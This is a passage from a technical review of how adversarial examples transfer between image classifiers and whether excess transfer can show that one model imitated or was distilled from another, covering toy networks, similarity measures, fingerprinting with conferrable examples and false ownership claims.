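Stevinson and colleagues next varied which classes tended to be active together in the data. In the first condition, the inputs were unrelated. In the second, classes tended to be active in pairs, and in the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in random seed. They measured how alike two networks were by correlating the cosines between class directions in one network with those in the other, which ignores rotation.

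| Classes that are active together | Similarity of geometry (6 classes in 2 dimensions) | Transfer rate (7 classes in 2 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The structure of the data caused separately trained networks to develop similar geometry, so attacks on one worked on the others. No network had learned from another's answers, so even if transfer does show that two networks have similar geometry, it doesn't show that one copied the other.

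In this toy network, though, similar geometry and similar function are almost the same thing. The network is linear and each class's input and output directions nearly coincide, so the angles and lengths of those directions determine the scores for every input. Data that made the geometry more alike therefore also made the functions more alike, and the experiment does not show which similarity caused the transfer.

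Adversarial examples can transfer fully between two networks whose geometry differs. Suppose an engineer modifies the four-class network by adding the second hidden activation to the first, and changes the output weights to subtract it again. The input directions for classes 1 and 2 used to be at right angles and are now 45 degrees apart. Every score is the same as before, so all adversarial examples transfer between the two versions.

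An independent replication in 2026 found the same trends in the toy networks, although the sizes of some effects differed. As a baseline, it also measured the cosine similarity between random perturbations and the formula. The similarity is about 0 for random perturbations in general, but those that fool the network average 0.64 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Part of the match between attack and formula therefore comes from the attack having worked, especially in the smallest network.

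Stevinson and colleagues suggest that data shape geometry because training keeps features that often occur together from interfering with each other. The replication only partly fits this explanation. Paired classes stayed nearly at right angles when the hidden layer had enough room, but they merged into a single direction when the layer was very narrow.

### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They added a narrow layer just before the class scores and used the angles between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the new one. For example, one attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted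 and actual effects was 0.89 when the added layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

Some of this correlation follows from the design. The last layer is linear, so how a small attack changes each class score depends only on the class's direction and on how the attack moves the bottleneck activations. If the attack lowers one class relative to another, the activations must move within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, which leaves few alternatives in two dimensions. Still, 0.89 is a close match. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50 classifiers, which stayed at least 94% accurate on CIFAR-10 even with the narrowest bottleneck.

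Networks trained from different seeds also arranged their class directions similarly, with a correlation of 0.99 for two dimensions and 0.80 for ten. This kind of agreement produced transfer in the toy networks, but these experiments examined the form of the attacks, not how often they transferred. Two further results suggest that the last layer's geometry may not explain much of the transfer between ordinary classifiers.

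Less interference did little to make the vision transformers more robust. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a lack of capacity. But the figures also suggest that most of it does not come from overlap in the last layer.

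The other result comes from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures. After further training on CIFAR-10, it classified almost every image correctly, and its class directions were evenly spaced in an order that differed from seed to seed. Stevinson and colleagues think that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange their classes similarly because they confuse the same pairs of classes. This influence disappears when a network makes almost no mistakes. If shared geometry in the last layer is the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these pretrained networks, so measuring that transfer would be a good test of the theory.

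Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is tight. Attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* goes further for toy models, reporting that changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. For ResNet18, it tests only the effect of robustness on superposition, because no method was available to control superposition in a real network.

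### Measured similarity and transfer

If similar geometry causes transfer in ordinary networks, pairs of networks with more similar activations should have higher transfer rates. Researchers usually measure this similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They show the same images to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. For each network, they then calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of images. CKA compares the two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score is high if images with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Rotating all of a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change the score, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

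Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks. They scored the similarity of each pair of networks by averaging CKA over pairs of layers, and the scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. They tested a range of attacks using four kinds of correlation and found no attack with a consistent relationship between similarity and transfer rate across the networks. For instance, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, but attacks between them had one of the lowest transfer rates.

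A decision tree that used the similarity score and the number of layers in each network predicted transfer rates better. For targeted attacks that do not use the source's gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true rate, but for all targeted attacks together, only 8% were. Similarity may have contributed little to the good result. The number of layers largely identifies a network, and the same networks appeared in the training and test pairs, so the tree could have learned which networks were easy to fool.

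This test provides only weak evidence for or against the theory. The similarity scores covered a narrow range, and most attacks transferred more than 90% of the time, which left little variation to explain. The transfer rates are also puzzling. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were made on, so most apparently succeeded more often after transfer. Targeted attacks also transferred more often than untargeted ones, the reverse of what other researchers usually find.

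CKA can be high even for two random networks, because of similarities among the test images, according to evidence cited in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024). It can also be high for networks that give different answers. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied networks trained to resist attack. On ImageNet, as the networks became more robust, their activations became more alike by CKA and three other measures, but their answers to ordinary images agreed less often. By most of the measures, the activations were more alike for images the networks disagreed about than for images they agreed about. The disagreement arose in the final classification layer, so CKA cannot detect it when applied to the layer before.

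### A similarity score made from transfer

Hwang and colleagues turn the average of the two directions of transfer into a similarity score. For networks A and B, let N be the number of images that both classify correctly. Let n(A→B) be the number of these on which an attack made on A fools B, and n(B→A) the number for the other direction. Their score is

SAT(A, B) = log max{ ε_s, 100 × [n(A→B) + n(B→A)] / 2N }

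SAT stands for "similarity by attack transferability", and ε_s is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined when the average transfer rate is zero. The score is the natural logarithm of that rate in per cent, so it cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6. An average rate of 32.5% gives a score of 3.48.

They applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. The type of network, such as convolutional network or transformer, affected the score most, and the design of the first layer also mattered a lot. They then trained many versions of two architectures, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-S, to see how much training mattered. Converting the average scores back to percentages gives typical transfer rates:

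| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 classifiers, the average score was 2.73, or about 15%. The gap between 15% and 69% is a reason for caution about imitators. When an imitator has the same architecture as its target, a high transfer rate may come entirely from the architecture and training method rather than from the target's answers. Hwang and colleagues left out models trained by distillation, so their results don't measure how much imitation adds to transfer.

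They acknowledge that nobody knows the true similarity between two architectures, so they checked the score indirectly. Averaging the outputs of two networks reduces errors most when the networks make different mistakes. Across 2,346 pairs, averaging tended to reduce errors less when the score was higher (a correlation of −0.32). This supports the score as a measure of how similarly two networks behave, but it is not evidence about their activations, which neither the score nor the check uses.

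In a separate distillation experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained 25 small vision transformers, each with a different teacher. When the teacher was also a transformer, students tended to perform better if their similarity score with the teacher was higher (a correlation of 0.70, though from few cases). With other kinds of teacher, students tended to perform better if the score was lower (−0.51). Hwang and colleagues suggest that a very different teacher helps by discouraging overfitting. If so, a student can benefit from its teacher's answers without initially resembling the teacher.

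### Why slightly robust networks transfer widely

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) write that a targeted attack that transfers from one network to another suggests that both rely on similar information and "use the information in the same way". Their experiments give reasons to doubt that both networks use it in the same way.

They made targeted attacks on versions of ResNet50 that had been through different amounts of adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and counted as successful only if the other network gave the chosen wrong class. A second experiment looked at activations. They perturbed one image until the ResNet50's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to an unrelated image. They then gave both images to another network and measured the cosine similarity of their activations there. The "slightly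 robust" ResNet50 below had learned to withstand perturbations with a total length of 0.1:

| Network attacked | Chosen class, ordinary source | Chosen class, slightly robust source | Similarity of activations, ordinary source | Similarity of activations, slightly robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
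| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The similarities are easier to compare within a row than between rows, because even unrelated images may have similar activations in some networks. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, had a similarity of 0.53 even though attacks from the ordinary source almost never worked on it.

Attacks made on the ordinary ResNet50 caused EfficientNetB4 to predict the chosen class 39.6% of the time, but when Springer and colleagues tried to transfer a whole pattern of activations, the similarity was only 0.09. They conclude that transfer between ordinary networks may depend on a slight overlap in features, or on a few very vulnerable features. The two experiments used different perturbations, so they don't show what happened inside EfficientNetB4 during a successful class attack. But they suggest that an attack can cause the same mistake in two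 ordinary networks even when their features aren't very similar.

Springer and colleagues attribute the success of slightly robust sources to the breadth of their features. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed by changing a few fragile patterns that other networks may not use. A little adversarial training makes those patterns less useful to the attacker, so the attack has to change features that many networks rely on. Too much training weakens transfer to ordinary networks, because the source no longer uses fragile patterns that those networks still use, and attacks on it don't change them. When the training budget rose from 0.1 to 1, success against VGG16 fell from 78.8% to 62.4%, although success against CLIP rose to 26.7%.

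*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) relates transfer to how smooth the source network's loss is and how closely its gradients match the attacked network's, rather than to activations. It derives a lower bound on transfer that rises as the gradients match more closely.

On either account, a high transfer rate can reflect the source network itself more than its similarity to a particular target. The slightly robust ResNet50 produced attacks that worked on convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, and it cannot closely resemble all of them. An attacker whose substitute happens to have broad features could often fool the target without copying much of it.

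### Tests that look inside both networks

A researcher has to look at the activations of both an imitator and its target to tell whether the two models have similar geometry, because a transfer rate alone cannot show this.

One method is model stitching, in which a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small connecting layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network classifies well, the later layers can use what the early layers supply. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that stitching has advantages over CKA because it ignores differences irrelevant to the task and can show that one network's activations are more useful than another's.

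Successful stitching can mislead, however. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected layers at different depths in small ResNets. The combined network could be very accurate even when the first network's layer came from much deeper than the layer it replaced. They suspect that the connecting layer found activations that happened to give similar results, rather than reproducing those the second network normally receives. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes networks that learned the same task from different visual cues and could still be stitched together.

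Two papers propose stricter stitching tests. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the connecting layer to match the second network's activations instead of the correct answers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) requires stitching to work in both directions, and shows that this tests whether each set of activations contains the other's information about the task. Passing that test establishes more than a transfer rate can, but two networks could still compute the same information in different ways.

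Stitching could also test transfer directly. A researcher could connect the imitator's early layers to the target's later layers, train the connecting layer on ordinary images only, and then give the combined network adversarial examples that fool both the imitator and the target. If the combined network made the same mistakes as the target, the perturbations would be having a similar effect partway through both networks. The researcher would need to repeat the test with an independent model in place of the imitator, since that model might do just as well.

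Another approach is to change the similarity and see whether transfer changes too. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that tries to block transferred attacks by fine-tuning a model to lower the CKA between its activations on harmful prompts and those of a second model. This is closer to a causal test than a correlation across existing networks. But fine-tuning can also change a model's answers, so a drop in transfer would not by itself show that the change in geometry caused it.

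Changing the activations during a single attack avoids this problem because it leaves the weights alone. Suppose an altered photograph of a cat makes both the target and the imitator answer "dog". A researcher finds a direction in the target's activations that represents floppy ears, and the closest matching direction in the imitator's. In each network, the researcher then resets the activation along that direction to its value for the unaltered photograph. If both networks return to "cat", both mistakes depended on the matched feature. If only the target does, the same wrong answer had different causes in the two networks.

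Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations of one network's activations rarely work on another's without alignment, so the matching step is essential. But the test could also go wrong at this step, because a flexible enough map between two networks can match almost anything. The researcher should therefore fit the map on one set of images and intervene on another, and check that resetting random directions by the same amount does not also restore the right answer.

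## Imitators compared with independently trained models

Adversarial examples can fool an independently trained model almost as often as an imitator, so a high transfer rate does not by itself show imitation. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) distilled an image classifier called VGG11 from a larger one, VGG19. Adversarial examples made on VGG19 fooled the distilled VGG11 69.7% of the time. They also trained a VGG11 on the correct labels alone and tested it with examples made on an unrelated network, a ResNet18. Those examples fooled it 69.0% of the time.

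Independently trained models are often fooled by the same adversarial examples, partly because, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, they learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. A transfer rate such as the 84% that Papernot and colleagues reached against MetaMind is therefore weak evidence about imitation unless it is compared with the rate for an independent model. The relevant evidence is excess transfer, the difference between the two rates on the same examples.

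### What students inherit from their teachers

To measure this difference, Ojha and colleagues trained distilled and independent students on ImageNet. They attacked 5,000 test images with five steps of the iterated fast gradient sign method, using the teacher's gradients, and kept the roughly 85% of attacked images that changed the teacher's answer. They then counted how many of those images also fooled each student.

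They tried three kinds of distillation. Some students learned to match the teacher's softened probabilities, and others its activations at a middle layer. A "contrastive" method made the student's last hidden activations resemble the teacher's for the same picture and differ from the teacher's for pictures of other classes. Each figure below is an average over two students:

| Examples made on | Students | Independent | Probabilities | Middle layer | Contrastive |
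|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (teacher) | ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG19 (teacher) | VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 (teacher) | ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT, a transformer (teacher) | ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| ResNet18 (unrelated) | VGG11, distilled from VGG19 or independent | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

The excess was between 4 and 8 percentage points with the ResNet50 teacher and between 7 and 17 with VGG19. The rates for independent students varied much more than this, from 22% to 62%, depending on the two architectures.

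For the distilled VGG11s, most of the excess was specific to their own teacher's examples and did not come from distillation making them easier to fool in general. When the examples came from an unrelated ResNet18 (last row of the table), these students did at most 1.7 points worse than the independent one. Ojha and colleagues ran this check for only one pair of architectures. The excess also does not seem to depend on the distilled students being better classifiers. Among ResNet18s distilled from the ResNet50, the teacher's adversarial examples still fooled students chosen to be no more accurate than the independent one more often than they fooled the independent one. The excess also appeared on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it ranged from 7 to 31 points across three pairs of architectures.

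These students were trained on the true labels as well as the target's answers, whereas an attacker who steals a model may have only the answers. Training on true labels presumably makes a student more like an independently trained model. A student trained only on the target's answers might therefore show a larger excess, but the experiment did not include one.

Distillation increased agreement with VGG19 more on adversarial examples than on ordinary images. An independently trained ResNet18 made the same prediction as VGG19 on 75.6% of ordinary validation images, and distillation raised this to between 76.5% and 78.4%. On adversarial examples, distillation raised agreement by 7 to 13 points. The students had therefore learned something about how their teacher responds to perturbed images without being trained on any.

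Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Suppose the teacher's scores at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are −1, 1 and 2. A student given only the labels learns that the first point is negative and the other two are positive, and many different lines separate the points that way. Matching the scores as well requires b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so the student then agrees with the teacher at every other point too. In general, the scores at m + 1 suitable points determine a linear classifier with m inputs. A deep network's scores on a set of photographs narrow down the function it computes but do not determine that function, let alone the network's weights.

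Ojha and colleagues found the same tendency in networks trained on handwritten digits. The teacher was trained on plain digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, and the students only on plain ones. The researchers measured how much the regions each student assigned to each class overlapped with the teacher's. For coloured digits, the overlap was 0.42 for a student trained independently, 0.67 for one trained to match the teacher's probabilities and 0.80 for one trained to match a middle layer of the teacher.

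The ResNet18s distilled from the transformer showed almost no excess transfer, between −0.4 and 1.5 points. They had still learned something from the transformer, since their accuracy on ordinary images rose from 70.0% to between 70.4% and 70.6%. A lack of excess transfer therefore does not show that a model learned nothing from the target's outputs.

Ojha and colleagues also compared activations inside some of the networks, using centred kernel alignment on 100 images. A ResNet18 distilled from ResNet50, a convolutional network, had activations more like its teacher's than an independently trained ResNet18 did. When the teacher was Swin-Tiny, a transformer, the similarity hardly rose except at the output. Excess transfer followed the same pattern, which is the paper's best evidence that it reflects shared computation. But distillation also made the students' answers more like the teacher's,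 and this could explain the transfer regardless of how the students computed those answers. Students trained directly on the teacher's activations do not settle the question either, because they had the largest excess transfer of the three methods when VGG19 taught VGG11 but the smallest when ResNet50 taught ResNet18.

### How much evidence a small excess provides

Suppose a company offers a ResNet18 that it either distilled from the ResNet50 or trained independently. Examples made on the ResNet50 fool independent ResNet18s 44.2% of the time and distilled ones about 50% of the time, taking a round figure from the middle of the range. An example that fools the suspect is then 0.5/0.442, or 1.131, times as likely if the suspect is an imitator. One that fails to fool it is 0.5/0.558, or 0.896, times as likely. If k out of n examples fool the suspect, and the results are independent of each other,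 they multiply the odds of imitation by

1.131ᵏ × 0.896ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This number is a likelihood ratio. A single example hardly changes the odds of copying. If the suspect is an imitator, about half the examples will fool it, and each pair of one success and one failure multiplies the odds by 1.0136. Multiplying them by 100 takes about 340 such pairs, or 680 examples. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, used because the ratios multiply. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 would then consider copying as likely as not.

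The result depends on a difference of about 39 examples, because an independent model would be fooled by about 301 of the 680 and an imitator by 340. Chance alone commonly shifts the imitator's count by 13 in either direction. The evidence would favor imitation over independence by a factor of only about 5 with 327 successes, but by about 2,000 with 353.

More seriously, the calculation treats both rates as known exactly. Networks trained in the same way from different random seeds have different transfer rates, and Ojha and colleagues trained only two students for each method. The error bar on their figure for students that matched the ResNet50's probabilities was 2.44 points, almost a third of the excess. The error bar for independent students was only 0.19 points, but two networks are too few to establish how much such networks vary.

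More examples do not solve this problem. They measure the suspect's own rate more precisely, but not how unusual that rate would be for an independent model. Suppose the rates of independent models follow a bell curve around 44.2% and those of imitators follow one around 50%, both with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. Even if an unlimited number of examples showed that the suspect's rate was exactly 50%, the likelihood ratio would be

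exp( 5.8² / (2 × 2.44²) ) ≈ 17

With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be about 2. The examples may not be independent either. If many of them are pictures of dogs with similar perturbations, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and 680 of them will provide less evidence than 680 independent examples would.

An evaluator can better distinguish imitators from independently trained models by testing many of each, or by finding examples on which the two kinds differ more, and Lukas and colleagues did both.

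### Examples chosen to single out imitators

Lukas and colleagues call an adversarial example "conferrable" if imitators repeat the target's wrong answer and independent models do not. To find such examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier, they trained 18 imitators on the target's labels and 18 independent models on the true ones. They scored each candidate x, with wrong class t, by

Confer(x, t) = T_imitators(x, t) × (1 − T_independent(x, t))

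where T is the share of models of that kind that answer t. If 17 of the 18 imitators and 5 of the 18 independent models answer t, the score is 0.944 × 0.722, or 0.68.

A share of models changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Lukas and colleagues therefore averaged the models' numerical outputs and searched for a perturbation that raised the imitators' average for some class while keeping the independent models' average low. Two other terms in the objective pushed the target away from its original answer and kept the imitators in agreement with the target. The researchers accepted only examples that scored at least 0.95. By the formula above, a single exception among the 36 models lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.944, so an accepted example had to separate the two groups completely.

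The difference between imitators and independent models was less clear among models that had not been used in the search. With a limit of 0.01 on the change to each pixel, new imitators gave the target's wrong answer 85% of the time and new independent models 42% of the time. With a limit of 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%. The larger perturbations transferred to imitators more often but reduced the gap from 43 percentage points to 23, so the attack with the higher transfer rate was the worse test for imitation.

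With rates of 85% and 42%, the same likelihood calculation requires about 12 examples to reach an average factor of 100, compared with 680 for the ordinary attack. With rates of 98% and 75%, it requires about 22. These figures again depend on the rates being exact and the examples being independent, but it would take much more variation between models to erase a gap of 43 points than a gap of 6.

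Lukas and colleagues tested this by comparing ten new imitators with ten new independent models, using 100 examples. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen imitator matches the target more often than a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing would give 0.5. Their examples scored 1.0, so every imitator matched the target more often than every independent model did. IPGuard, an earlier method that uses examples close to the target's decision boundary, scored 0.63. Imitators gave the intended wrong answer on only 17.6% of IPGuard's examples, and independent models on 16.3%.

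Even with a perfect ranking of 20 models, a high match is not conclusive in itself. With a pixel limit of 0.025, independent models matched the target's wrong answers more than half the time, although the search was designed to exclude such agreement. Random guessing would match 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues suggest two reasons. The examples often involved pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, where any model that errs is likely to make the same error. Models trained on the same dataset also tend to share weaknesses. Independent models trained on CINIC, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, matched the target much less often.

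The test can also miss imitators. Lukas and colleagues set the threshold for calling a model a copy at a 75% match, for a pixel limit of 0.025. When an imitator trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, its match fell to 15%, far below the usual figure for an independent model, although it was about as accurate as the target (89.75% against 89.3%). The test also failed when the imitator was pretrained on small ImageNet images and then trained on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the target. This imitator exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues think this may have left too few updates for it to acquire the target's weaknesses. When the same pretrained network was trained on CINIC images instead, the test still identified it as a copy.

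Adding true labels to the imitator's training set also lowered the match, which supports the suspicion that true labels reduced the excess in Ojha and colleagues' experiments. The test still worked when up to half of the labels were true.

### Copied function or copied computation

For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues selected their examples using only ResNet20 models, yet imitators with other architectures, such as DenseNet and VGG, still matched the target. They then repeated the experiment on 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, this time using several architectures in the search as well. The target was again a ResNet20:

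| Architecture of the tested model | Imitator gives the target's wrong answer | Independent model does | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97% | 47% | 50 points |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 points |

If the match depended on copying the target's internal steps, it should be much weaker in networks built differently. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. VGG19 has no such connections, so it cannot carry out the same sequence of operations. The VGG19 imitator's raw match was 21 points lower than the ResNet20 imitator's. But the independently trained VGG19 also matched less often, so the imitator's excess over it fell by only 8 points.

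Different architectures could still learn similar intermediate features, such as detectors for fur or wheels, and the experiment neither tests for this nor rules it out. The score used to select the examples depends only on the models' answers, and the imitators learned from the target's outputs. One imitator, trained by the label-only method of Papernot and colleagues, matched the target on 90% of the examples. Lukas and colleagues describe conferrable examples as lying where the boundaries of imitators and independent models differ, which is a claim about the models' input-output functions. A model that computed the target's function by different means would pass the test perfectly.

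So the high excess is good evidence that these imitators copied parts of the target's function that independent models do not learn, including its answers to some inputs outside the training set, but it is not good evidence that they copied its computation.

### Choosing examples to incriminate an innocent model

An accuser who selects the examples can choose ones that fool independently trained models as well as imitators. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used such examples in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* to make independent models look stolen. In the schemes they studied, the accuser registers a set of inputs and expected answers, and a judge later checks how often the suspect model gives those answers. The accuser knows nothing about the suspect model and may have to register the examples before it exists, but needs only data similar to its training data and examples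 that transfer widely.

Liu and colleagues report that their false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, including the one by Lukas and colleagues, and against the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar result for several fingerprinting methods. After an attack with the one-step fast gradient sign method, independent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

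The judge's threshold does not prevent this. Liu and colleagues discuss setting it at the highest match among some independent models, which makes false claims easy, or at the lowest match among some imitators, which helps thieves escape. They consider an average of the two kinds more sensible. In each case, the judge must choose one threshold for all claims in advance, using the judge's own model and examples. An accuser's examples may transfer much more widely than the judge's. To measure excess transfer, the judge would have to test the accuser's examples on independent models that the accuser did not help choose.

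The result also depends on which models the judge compares. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) examines how fingerprinting benchmarks generate pairs of models and how easy those pairs are to tell apart. An AUC of 1.0 on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on a harder one.

### When independent models make the same mistake

A test that requires the suspect to repeat the target's exact wrong answer still needs a baseline, because independently trained models may also give that answer, even with many wrong answers possible. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested how often independent models make the same mistake. They used three image datasets with ten classes each, and counted an attack only if both networks had classified the original image correctly and the attack had fooled the source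 network.

In most of the shared failures, both networks made the same mistake. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between the overall transfer rate and the same-mistake rate was above 0.99, so the two rates ranked the pairs in almost the same order. Untargeted attacks still often produced the same mistake on a set of aircraft photographs with 100 classes, where random errors would coincide about 1% of the time, so the agreement was not merely a result of having only ten classes to choose from.

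The same-mistake rate also depends heavily on the attack. In one experiment, Waseda and colleagues made targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 and tested them on an independent VGG-16. They then repeated the attacks, this time making perturbations that would fool the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together:

| Result for 5,000 images | Attack on ResNet-18 alone | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
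| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different mistakes | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same mistake | 426 | 842 |

When the attacks were made against two networks at once, the share of those fooling the ResNet-18 that led the VGG-16 to the same mistake rose from 9% to 28%. Neither the ResNet-18 nor the VGG-16 had changed, and neither had learned from the other. Waseda and colleagues argue that attacking two networks at once favours patterns that many networks use over those specific to the ResNet-18.

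Different mistakes don't prove that two models are independent either. Networks with the same architecture and starting weights still made different mistakes on about 20% of the examples from one targeted attack. Larger perturbations increased the number of shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues think a single perturbation can contain patterns for two wrong classes, which two networks weigh differently. To test this, they made perturbations that led one network to one wrong class and a second network to another, and succeeded with more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, labelled with either the first network's wrong class or the second's. When the two attacked networks were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, the new networks classified 50% to 59% of ordinary test images correctly with either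 set of labels, so the altered images contained useful patterns for both classes. The result was less consistent when the attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, with one new network scoring only 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

Same-mistake transfer therefore needs a baseline as much as ordinary transfer does. Lukas and colleagues provide one by counting only matching wrong answers for both imitators and independently trained models. Ojha and colleagues report only whether the students failed, so the extra failures they found could include mistakes that differ from the teacher's.

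### Shared ancestry and robust training

The choice of independent model can change the baseline by more than imitation changes the transfer rate. In their study of deepfake detectors, Mamede and colleagues combined six basic architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. One kind of pretraining used ImageNet and the other used face recognition. This let them compare pairs of detectors that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, while holding the others fixed. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The other looked for perturbations that still worked after small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table gives the increase in transfer rate, in percentage points:

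| Shared by both detectors | AutoAttack | Attack designed to survive small image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact basic architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared pretraining is a particular problem for detecting imitation. Two companies may download the same public network and fine-tune it separately, without either seeing the other's outputs. In the experiments of Mamede and colleagues, a common kind of pretraining added 9 to 21 points to the transfer rate, more than distillation from the ResNet50 added in the experiments of Ojha and colleagues. The tasks and attacks differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between random seeds.

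These effects depend on the attack as well as on the pair of detectors, so a baseline measured with one attack cannot be reused for another. For example, training both detectors on the same fakes hardly mattered under AutoAttack but had the second-largest effect under the other attack.

Robust training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples, also changes the baseline rate of transfer. *Defense That Attacks* made adversarial examples on four architectures and tested them on eight larger networks, using standard and robust versions of each. On examples from standard models, standard models were 32.9% accurate and robust models were 48.1% accurate. On examples from robust models, the figures were 26.6% and 13.2%. The errors include pictures that the models would have got wrong without an attack. The attacks could also change pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 255, enough to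 damage a picture for many models at once.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* addresses both problems by using only images that every model classifies correctly and limiting changes to 4/255. Transfer rates are then much lower, partly because robust models are hard to fool. The paper therefore divides each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same model. Adversarial examples made against a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a direct attack, a ratio of about 0.01. Examples made against a robust Swin-B, a transformer, fooled a robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a direct attack, a ratio of 0.32. The ratio was higher for the second pair, whose models had different architectures but were both trained to be robust.

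Springer and colleagues found that robustness in the source model alone can raise the transfer rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, a simple attack on a standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard models 6.2% of the time on average. The same attack on a robust Swin-B fooled standard models 78.5% of the time.

If an evaluator compares a robust suspect with a standard independent model, the difference may come from robust training rather than copying. Comparing models with different training objectives can mislead in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between such models, such as networks trained on labels and networks trained to match two altered versions of the same picture. An independent model whose objective differs from the suspect's would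 therefore make the baseline too low and the excess too high.

A fair comparison therefore needs independent models that share the suspect's architecture, pretraining, data, objective and degree of robustness. There must be enough of them to measure the variation between seeds. A researcher who trains both the imitators and the independent models can arrange this. An outsider who can only query a commercial model usually does not know how its makers trained it, and would have to try several plausible baselines and check whether the excess transfer remains with each one.

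## Imitation-trained language models

People usually build a language model that imitates another by taking a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and training it a little further on the target's answers. If the imitator and the target then fail on the same input, the imitator may have learned the failure from those answers. It may also have failed on that input before it was trained on them, because the two models had similar pretraining or even started from the same pretrained weights.

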